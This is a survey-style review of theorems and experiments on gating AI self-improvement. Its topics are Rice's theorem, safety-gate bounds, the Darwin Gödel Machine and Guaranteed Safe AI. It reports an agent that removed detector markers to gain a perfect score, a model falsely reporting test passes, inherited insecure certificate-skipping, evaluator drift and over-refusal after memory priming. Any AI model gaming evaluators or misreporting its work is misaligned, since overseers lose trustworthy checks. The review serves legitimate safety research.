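Critics can object that no practical AI system chooses its actions by proof. In the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

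*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents MIRI's broader argument that, where mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is insufficient without a formal understanding of why a system should work outside the tests. It uses chess as an analogy. No computer can build the full tree of possible games, but programmers needed the idea of that tree before they could justify the shortcuts in practical chess programs. On this view, tiling agents could similarly provide the idea needed to justify practical approaches to self-improvement.

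The analogy depends on whether practical reasoners face an obstacle like the one Löb's theorem creates. A reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, in comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took MIRI to believe that obstructions to proof would also obstruct practical robust reasoners. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its view. Armstrong's observation that the theorem already fails for probabilistic reasoning counts against the strong version of the claim. Demski and colleagues avoid the theorem but still need unrealistic assumptions to get a tiling result, though the difficulties they describe come mostly from limited computing power.

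A developer who uses one AI model to assess the next therefore faces more danger from a mistake the models share than from a logical contradiction. If the first model approves the second because they reason alike, the assessment will miss any error they have in common. Outside evidence could reveal the error, such as a test result that neither model produced or a proof that a separate program has checked.

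## Limits on automatic gates for self-modification: the theorems of 2026

A developer who wants a check that does not share a model's mistakes might use an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a separate program that reviews each update. Several preprints from 2026 examine what such a gate can guarantee. None mentions peer review by a journal or conference, though two include machine-checked proofs of some of their results.

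The most general result is in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs if it must always reach a verdict.

### A program that contradicts the gate

Moser and colleagues treat agents as programs. To keep the proof simple, they give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and a score of 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. An update from p to q is an improvement if q scores higher than p. The gate is also a program, which receives p and q and always stops with a verdict.

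Suppose somebody has written a sound and complete gate. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. Now let the candidate q work as follows:

1. Run the gate on the update from p to q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Step 1 requires q to have access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always stops, q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and the gate has accepted an update that brings no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. Either way, the gate is not both sound and complete.

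Suppose a gate runs each candidate for 1,000 steps and accepts it if it outputs 1 in that time. When q runs this gate on itself, the gate simulates q, which runs the gate again, and so on. After 1,000 steps the simulated q has produced no output, so the gate rejects it. The real q then outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, although it would never accept a bad replacement for p.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its success rate on a set of tasks or its expected reward in an environment, provided that some programs score higher than others. Steps 2 and 3 then run a program known to score low or one known to score high.

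### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice's 1953 theorem gives the exact form of the limit on automatic checks that Pezzè and Young describe. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no check that always stops can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For any program M, we can build a candidate that first runs M and then outputs 1. Under the score above, this candidate scores 1 if and only if M halts, so a gate that classified every such candidate correctly would solve the halting problem.

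Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a recipe for constructing a candidate that defeats a given gate, which they call the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking. In practice, a system that games its evaluator only has to find something the check overlooks, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written, so a gate can easily check that an update changes fewer than 100 lines or leaves a certain file alone. Designers can therefore restrict a system to proposing kinds of update whose text determines the behaviour they care about.

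Moser and colleagues provide versions of this theorem and their next two in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Such a check shows that the conclusions follow from the definitions. Readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe the gates developers use.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

A developer may not need a verdict on every candidate. It might be enough for a search program to find one improvement in any list that contains one. The search program may even read the code that generates the list.

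Moser and colleagues show that this is also impossible in general. They construct a generator whose first proposal, q, computes which proposal the search program will choose from the generator's list. The program q outputs 0 if the choice is q and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p, which scores 0. If the search program chooses q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. If it chooses a copy of p or reports that the list contains no improvement, then q outputs 1, and the search program has missed an improvement.

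A gate could also toss coins and be allowed some errors, say a wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any update. Suppose it always stops after at most three tosses. There are only eight possible sequences of tosses, so a second program could try them all and accept the update if the gate accepts at least half the time. This second program would be deterministic and make no errors, which the first theorem rules out. The same argument works for any number of tosses, as long as the gate stops on every sequence.

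Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a system to construct the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the system can learn to predict the gate from which of its proposals pass. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always stops with a verdict. But this does not settle whether people would judge updates any better.

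### What a time limit recovers

The impossibility no longer holds if developers limit how long each candidate may run, how many candidates they consider, and how long the generator may take to produce each one. They can then test the candidates in order and take the first that scores higher than p within the time limit. This procedure always stops, and it is sound and complete for the *bounded score*, which gives a program 1 only if it outputs 1 in time.

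The self-referential trick fails here because, to contradict the search, q would have to run all of it, including the test of q. That takes longer than q's time limit, so q's bounded score is 0 and the search correctly passes over it.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that act in an environment, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations, and the developers must be able to calculate the exact probability of each observation. The verifier then adds up the rewards over every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories, so the calculation may take far too long to carry out, even though it is possible in principle.

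### How accepted updates can make a system worse

A gate that is perfect for the bounded score can still approve a series of updates that steadily reduces the number of tasks the program can solve. Moser and colleagues construct an example with a set of tasks and a time limit for each. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the program fast enough to get credit for one task but makes it fail on another.

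| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the bounded score rises each time. It cannot detect the new failures because they occur on tasks that had already exceeded the time limit. No program in the sequence refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

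A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with one. They do not establish how fast the decline could be if a system adapted its proposals to the schedule of these checks.

In this example, the true score can decline but can never fall below the bounded score, because every task solved in time counts toward both. Updates can destroy only abilities that the benchmark did not count. Many real benchmarks lack this protection, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

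### Sound gates that reject improvements

The first theorem still allows a gate that is sound but incomplete, such as the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof for each rewrite.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, because the old program's score can be impossible to prove. Running the new program until it outputs 1 proves that it scores 1. But the proof must also establish that the old program never outputs 1. If the old program runs forever, no finite run can show this, and no proof system can prove it in every such case.

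The theorem shows that any sound gate rejects infinitely many acceptable updates, but it doesn't give the rate at which a gate would reject the updates that a real system proposes. Java's check for uninitialized variables also rejects infinitely many correct programs, and programmers get used to writing code that passes it.

### Risk and usefulness over a million changes

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, which Arsenios Scrivens published in March 2026, calculates rates for a gate that accepts or rejects a system's changes to its own parameters. At each step n, the system proposes a change, which the gate accepts with probability δₙ if it is unsafe and with probability tₙ, the true-positive rate, if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to stay finite and the sum of all the tₙ to grow without limit.

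The conditions conflict when safe and unsafe changes look alike. Suppose the gate examines some features x of each change and accepts the change if x lies in a region A. Let L(x) be the likelihood ratio, which states how many times more common x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Write E for an average over unsafe changes, and let 1_A be 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Then

δ = E[1_A] and t = E[L · 1_A].

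The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, gives

t ≤ √E[L²] · √E[1_A] = C√δ, where C = √E[L²].

If the gate must make δ tiny, t must also be small. C is larger when the features separate safe from unsafe changes more clearly. Scrivens uses the more general Hölder's inequality to replace √δ with δ^β for other exponents β below 1.

Suppose that δₙ falls as 1/n³. Then √δₙ is 1/n^1.5, and these terms add up to about 2.6. With C = 1.65, the tₙ add up to at most 4.3, so on average the gate would accept at most about four safe changes, however long the system ran.

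Scrivens proves a similar limit whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. For slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), the limit can fail, and a classifier may satisfy both conditions. Scrivens acknowledges this exception and adds a second bound for any finite number of steps.

To illustrate the second bound, suppose the features reduce to a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones, so the separation is 1. A total risk budget of 1, spread evenly over a million steps, allows a δ of one in a million. The gate must set its threshold at 4.75, which an unsafe change exceeds about once in a million cases. A safe change must be 3.75 standard deviations above its own average to pass, and the probability of that is about 0.000087. The gate therefore accepts about 87 changes over a million steps. No other gate with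 the same information can do better, and spreading the risk unevenly would lower the total.

The figure of 87 applies when every proposal is safe. If only half were, the gate would accept about 44 safe changes. The risk budget is calculated for the opposite case, where every proposal is unsafe and the gate would accept one of them on average. The ceiling slows a system down but never stops it, because it keeps rising with the number of steps, from 9 at a hundred steps to 87 at a million.

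Scrivens calls the accepted changes improvements, but the calculation only requires them to be safe, so a change that does nothing would count. The paper assumes an oracle, a resource-intensive procedure that labels every change correctly, but does not define "safe". The theorems compare gates with this oracle, so they cannot show whether its labels match what people would consider safe.

### Accepting only small changes

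Scrivens contrasts the 87 with about 500,000 accepted changes for a sound verifier, which implies that the verifier accepts half of the safe changes. The proposed verifier starts from a system known to be safe and accepts only changes too small to make it unsafe.

Suppose a robot's path comes no closer than m to any obstacle, and changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L × d, where L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Then any change smaller than r = m/L moves the path by less than m, and the robot still misses every obstacle. The gate only has to check that the change is smaller than r, so the settings it accepts form a ball of radius r around the original parameters.

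*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests this on a simulated robot with 240 parameters. The margin m was 0.326 and the estimate of L was 44.57, so r was about 0.0073. The margin came from 100 fixed pairs of starting points and targets, so the robot might still hit an obstacle on any other journey.

The number of changes that fall inside the ball depends on their size. The random changes in the classifier tests on this robot had a standard deviation of 0.01 for each parameter. At that scale, according to the paper's appendix, the verifier accepts fewer than one change in a million, so a million steps would produce less than one accepted change on average. The classifiers would not do much better. In the three other simulated systems where Scrivens measured the separation, it was below 0.1, which would lower the classifiers'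 ceiling from 87 to less than 2.

Scrivens reaches an acceptance rate of around half by making the changes 30 times smaller. In one 500-step run at this scale, the verifier accepted every change, and all of them were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same result. The gap between 87 and 500,000 therefore comes largely from the smaller changes.

The ball test sorts changes into two classes, as a classifier does, although Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification instead of classification. The bound does not apply to the test because the bound depends on safe and unsafe changes overlapping in the features the gate examines, and the ball contains no unsafe changes. For the same reason, the bound would not apply to a classifier that used distance from the original parameters as a feature. Both approaches depend on knowing m and L, which requires a model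 of how the parameters affect behaviour.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Qwen

The theory paper includes a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens attached small trainable matrices with 147,456 parameters and changed only those. A change counted as safe if it kept the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, below twice its original value. A model that wrote fluent instructions for a crime would count as safe if its perplexity stayed below this limit.

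All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported true-positive rate of 0.352 is 50 divided by these 142 safe changes, so it depends on how many test changes Scrivens chose to draw from inside the ball. Fifty safe samples are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The proof would rule out failures if L were correct, but Scrivens estimated L from random probes and multiplied the result by five as a precaution.

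The companion experiments show that this kind of estimate can be wrong. Scrivens let systems move further from their starting parameters by checking them again near the edge of each ball and drawing a new ball around the new parameters. A simulated arm improved steadily over ten balls. When Scrivens added obstacles, four of five runs had no errors, but in the fifth the verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 checks. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe change, so at least one of the verifier's assumptions must have been false. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated L mathematically instead of estimating it. The resulting balls were tiny, with a radius of 0.00003 for the largest controller.

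All 18 classifiers that Scrivens tested on the 240-parameter robot failed the two conditions. One deep network classified its training examples perfectly, but its false-acceptance rates still added up to 52 over the test. These results show that the classifiers were poor at the thresholds used, but add little support for the theorem about infinite sequences, because any gate with a constant error rate, however small, fails the first condition.

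The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, over 200 training steps. The ball covered 158 steps, and the oracle, a set of ten adversarial prompts, approved the other 42. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts, the ball covered 151 steps, but the oracle rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined, and the final model also failed. The share of steps that the ball covered barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that share would not have known that ten prompts were too few.

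### Better search or wider permissions

A self-improving agent may solve more tasks after an update because it searches better or because it is now allowed to do things that were previously forbidden. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these cases. If the new gate accepts nothing that the old one would have rejected, and the agent uses only resources that the old rules permitted, the update can only help it find solutions more often, not solve tasks that were previously out of reach.

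Lu tested this with small programs that combine eight yes/no inputs through seven operators. The repair agent had to choose AND, OR or XOR for each operator so that the program matched a target. It needed 1,094 checks on average when it tried combinations blindly, but only about 10 when each failed check also returned an input on which the program was wrong. Both methods could reach the same 2,187 targets.

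Under stricter rules, the agent could change only the four operators that read the inputs directly, and the final operator had to remain AND. For example, the target might be to output 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. When the first four are 1 and the last four are 0, the correct output is 1, but any combination of AND, OR and XOR turns four zeros into 0, so the final AND outputs 0. No search method can solve this task until somebody relaxes the rules. A benchmark score alone would not show that the rules had changed.

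Lu also calculates the risk of choosing a bad successor. Suppose a bad candidate has a one-in-four chance of passing any single evaluation. If it needs to pass only one of three evaluations, it gets through 58 per cent of the time, but if it needs at least two, this falls to 16 per cent. To keep the total risk across 100 such decisions to 5 per cent, Lu's formula requires at least 137 evaluations of each candidate. The formula assumes that each evaluation passes a bad candidate at most a third of the time and that errors are independent, which they are not if an AI judge repeats the same mistake in every evaluation. Lu used OpenAI's Codex to help develop and check the proofs, and has verified some of the supporting results in Lean.

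### Whether safety survives the next change

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita posted in June 2026, applies Rice's theorem to the update rule T, which turns each version of a system into the next. Suppose the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour. Then whether T preserves a program's safety status also depends only on that program's behaviour. If T preserves it for some programs but not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether T does so.

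The theorem assumes that T makes at least one safe program unsafe. It does not apply if designers can restrict T so that this never happens.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two stronger conclusions that do not follow. The first is that no algorithm can predict whether a program will remain safe, even if the program is known to be safe now. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and T restricts each program to a single input, which makes every safe program unsafe. An algorithm given only safe programs can therefore always answer "no" and be correct.

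There is a counterexample to the second conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. Suppose version n prints the number n and stops, and T replaces version n with version n + 1. Every version behaves differently, but a short proof by induction shows that they all stop.

Because real computers have finite memory, a verifier could in principle follow a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, but even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The paper also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list every statement true of all finite configurations. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works in every case. Designers who limit a system to updates of a known form can still look for a proof that covers all of them, but they give up any improvement that does not fit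 the form.

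## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-rewriting accepted by benchmark score

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that rewrites its own code and tries each new version on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. The original Gödel machine required proof that a change would help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped this requirement because they consider such proof impossible in practice for most changes. A new tool for running tests, for example, may confuse the language model that has to use it, even though the tool looks certain to help a programming assistant.

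The program is a *coding agent*, which lets a language model read, write and run code. Since rewriting the agent is a programming task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at improving itself.

### One cycle

A run starts from a single agent with two tools. One runs commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites whole files. Each cycle then has five steps:

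1. A selection procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a child that can still edit code attempts 50 more, and the best agents then attempt another 140.
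5. The child joins the archive with its score, unless it fails to compile or can no longer edit code.

In one such cycle, the parent created a child by replacing the command that overwrote whole files with one that swaps an exact piece of text and fails if that text is missing or appears more than once. Many agents descended from this child. Later changes made agents attempt a task several times and use another model to choose the best attempt.

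The gate in step 5 is very permissive, because a child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score matters when the program chooses parents. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20 per cent gets 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The program can therefore return to any agent that has not reached a perfect score. In the SWE-bench run, two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score, so a rule that required every step to raise the score would have blocked that route.

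The agent could rewrite its tools, its instructions and the way it organised its work, but not the language model's parameters, the selection procedure or the tests. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it would require more computing and add complexity.

### Scores and controls

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects. Polyglot's tasks are smaller, span several programming languages, and mostly involve writing a solution in one file. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the Polyglot tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everything else.

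| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows how much of the gain depended on *self*-improvement. When the starting agent made all the changes, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Improved agents seemed to be better at modifying code, since 51.3 per cent of the full system's agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made all the changes. Without an archive there was hardly any progress, because one bad change handicapped every later one.

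The full system also spent more, about $22,000 on its SWE-bench run compared with about $10,000 each for the runs without self-improvement or without an archive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites later evidence that evolving agents can lose their advantage over simple search when both have comparable budgets. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the remaining 11 points came from better improvers.

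Choosing the best of many agents also inflates scores. Suppose 40 child agents are only as good as the starting agent, and each has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The luckiest would score about 31 per cent on average. Luck cannot plausibly explain a score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks, but it may have contributed to the Polyglot result. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for selection and 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, while the starting agent's score was almost the same on both.

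### Transfer to other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the changes were useful outside the conditions that had produced them.

| Agent developed on | Tested on | Starting agent | Developed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
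| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench agent's results support this well, but the Polyglot agent raised the scores of the two Claude models by only about one point each. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent even scored slightly higher than o3-mini in the rewritten agent, so replacing the model raised the score more than 80 cycles of rewriting did.

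In another test, the system developed an agent using only Polyglot's Python tasks. This agent did about as well in other languages as one developed on tasks in all the languages, which suggests that it had learned more than tricks for Python.

These are useful checks against overfitting, where a system learns the peculiarities of its tests instead of the general skill. But all of them measure whether code passes tests, so an agent that wrote working code with a security hole could score as well as one that wrote secure code.

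### A perfect score without a repair

A smaller experiment shows how the system could pass a test without serving the test's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a remedy, scoring each agent on whether it avoided such false reports.

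Whenever a tool ran, the agent's code put special markers in the record. If the model invented a tool call, it tended to copy the markers too, so the researchers' detector searched for them in the model's text. Over 150 cycles, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine measures, such as removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. This left the model able to invent results without the detector finding them.

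The researchers wanted truthful reports, and the specification they could check was that no markers appear in the model's text. This specification worked only if genuine tool calls left markers for a false report to copy. For an aircraft, such assumptions are mostly about the outside world. Here the assumption was about code the agent could edit, and the agent's edits made it false.

This still happened when the checking code was hidden from the agent, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was more frequent when the agent could see the code. They discovered the fault because they knew what the score was supposed to measure and looked at what the agent had changed. A program that compared only scores would have selected the agent with the perfect score of 2.

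### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, also had faults. Zhang and colleagues described all of its tasks as solvable and chose it because people had screened them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

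OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they might pass those problems by remembering the answers.

These faults don't invalidate the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same benchmark. A test that rejects every correct solution would lower both scores. But the faults could have affected which agents became parents, and the diagnosing model could read the hidden tests, including any unreasonable requirements in them. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of solutions tailored to particular tests. The gain on Polyglot, which they consider less likely to be in the models' training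 data, also suggests that some of the improvement was real.

Most agents were also tested on a narrow range of software. The first 60 SWE-bench tasks, which decided their scores, came from just two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

Later systems select and make modifications differently. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by scoring an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore be a good choice if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, which leaves little opportunity to benchmark them separately before use.

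Hyperagents (2026) goes further by letting a meta-agent modify both the task agent, which does the work, and its own method for making improvements. Pu and colleagues regard comparisons with a fixed meta-agent as some of the strongest evidence so far that a revised improvement procedure can produce better updates. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) that shows how such a system can pass on a fault.

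Roesner and Kohno contaminated the benchmark with tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has confirmed. To complete these tasks, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip checking website certificates. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for new, harmless tasks. Further development on a clean benchmark did not remove the problem, since testing whether code works does not penalise skipping the check.

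### Drift over repeated updates

If a system can also revise its evaluator, its score may rise only because the evaluator has become more lenient. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) examines agents whose skills and evaluation metrics change together. Pu and colleagues report that when they removed the fixed reference points for evaluation, a metric for written reports came to pass almost everything. A separate skill score improved during the same experiment, so anyone watching only that score would have missed that the metric had stopped distinguishing good reports from bad ones.

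*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained repeatedly on their own output. The models' reviews became more favourable while their code got worse. Such failures are worse than the loss in Moser and colleagues' theorem on time-limited benchmarks, where the true score could never fall below the measured one.

Behaviour can drift even when the evaluator stays the same. *SAHOO* (Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) studied recursive self-improvement over a limited sequence of updates, and Pu and colleagues cite it as evidence that alignment-related outcomes can shift during those updates. Another experiment kept the model and tests fixed and changed only what a web-browsing agent remembered. The agent was more likely to take unsafe actions when it had memories of completing harmless tasks. Memories of refusals made unsafe actions rarer but also led the agent to refuse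 more legitimate requests.

Retraining can have similar effects. In a study of political preferences in news writing, a Llama model became more biased over three rounds of training, and the bias grew more with synthetic data than with real data.

These studies show that drift can happen under the conditions tested. They cover few updates and very different systems, so they don't provide a general rate of drift for self-improving agents. Pu and colleagues find particularly little evidence on whether a system stays safe after it revises its improvement procedure and keeps using the revised version.

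### A gate with five fixed invariants

One response is to prevent the system from changing the rules of acceptance. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a gate for an open-source agent system called Antahkarana. The gate has five invariants, which are conditions that must hold for every change:

- The system adopts a change only after a verified improvement, never after a tie or a decline, and only if the change has also passed tests with deliberate attacks.
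- The system cannot edit the criteria for acceptance.
- Operators can undo any adopted change in one step.
- The system cannot adopt a change on the strength of old tests alone.
- The gate measures correctness with an outside check and ignores how confident the model claims to be.

A checking program confirmed these invariants for all 72 combinations of inputs that a small model of the gate can receive. Soni also ran the checker on five broken versions of the gate, one for each invariant, and it rejected all five. This test was sensible because a faulty checker might approve everything.

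In a trial with a small language model, accuracy on questions not used to develop the change rose from 20 to 70 per cent after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed itself. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. The system adopted no changes for types of task that a model could already solve.

The proof shows that the gate follows its rules when it receives an input such as "verified improvement", but it does not cover the test that produces this input. In the trial, the rise to 70 per cent was measured in one run, and Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests. The rise also concerns the adoption of a good strategy and does not show what happens after hundreds of changes.

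Soni presents longer-term evidence for an earlier set of six invariants, the most important of which is that no action can bypass a central control. The invariants stayed the same through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. However, the proof that no action can bypass the control is for a model with 291 states. An unchanged model will pass the same check every time, so the result applies to a new release only if the model still matches the code. Soni tests the match by replaying records of the program's actions through the model. The model accepted a million records, but they were synthetic.

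### What the remedies leave unchecked

Fresh held-out tests make it harder for a system to succeed by adapting to known questions. Like a secret gate, they become less effective with use, so developers have to keep writing new ones. They also detect only the kinds of faults they are designed to check for. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the tasks were new to the agents, but only a security test could expose the insecure code.

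Better tests can narrow this gap. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, which builds small test suites by measuring how well they detect deliberate alterations to a program. On one coding agent, its suites rejected 59.9 per cent of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3 per cent for the project's ordinary tests. They still missed about two in five of these revisions, and they rejected 4 per cent of those that left behaviour unchanged. Somebody also has to decide which changes are acceptable, because the developer may want the agent's behaviour to change.

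A gate that the system cannot edit would prevent the kind of decline described in *Who Grades the Grader?*, provided its criteria were right to begin with. It would not necessarily have stopped the agent that removed the markers, because that agent changed only the detector's input, which came from the agent's own code. Designers would have to prevent the system from editing the logging as well as the scoring. A fixed gate also keeps any errors it starts with. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had treated SWE-bench Verified as permanent, it would have continued to penalise correct solutions after people had found the benchmark's errors.

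People can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, as Zhang and colleagues did with the missing markers. Their archive helps because it records which change produced each agent. A few people can read 80 changes to a small program, but a faster system could produce far more. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex to understand.

Soni requires human approval only for the riskier changes to the system's safety policy, those that loosen a rule. The system may adopt a stricter rule by itself if the rule passes the tests. A fixed comparison of the old and new policies determines whether a change is stricter or looser. This protects against a gradual loss of safeguards, but it gives less protection against the opposite failure, seen in the web-browsing agent, where a system becomes more cautious until it refuses reasonable requests.

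## Guaranteed Safe AI: proof against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for any powerful or safety-critical system to have a quantitative guarantee about how its actions will affect the world. This is a stronger requirement than passing a gate for a coding agent, which tests what the agent does on selected tasks. The paper's 17 authors include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex.

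Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People could therefore require the system to prove that each action it recommends is safe, without having to understand how it works. Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious, saying that Guaranteed Safe AI may be necessary. They also mention another route, which is to extract a readable program from a neural network and prove properties of that program.

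### The three parts and their levels

A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. In a verification theorem, the world model belongs to φ and the specification is ψ.

In their work on the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran could study collisions only after they had modelled how the aircraft move, which shows why a world model is necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes such as collisions. They grade each part of their approach by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

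| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that people cannot inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
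| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify physical law soundly | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
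| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees strong only if they come from verifiers at levels 8 to 10. Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors rigorously and its human users more loosely.

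### Keeping a hospital supplied

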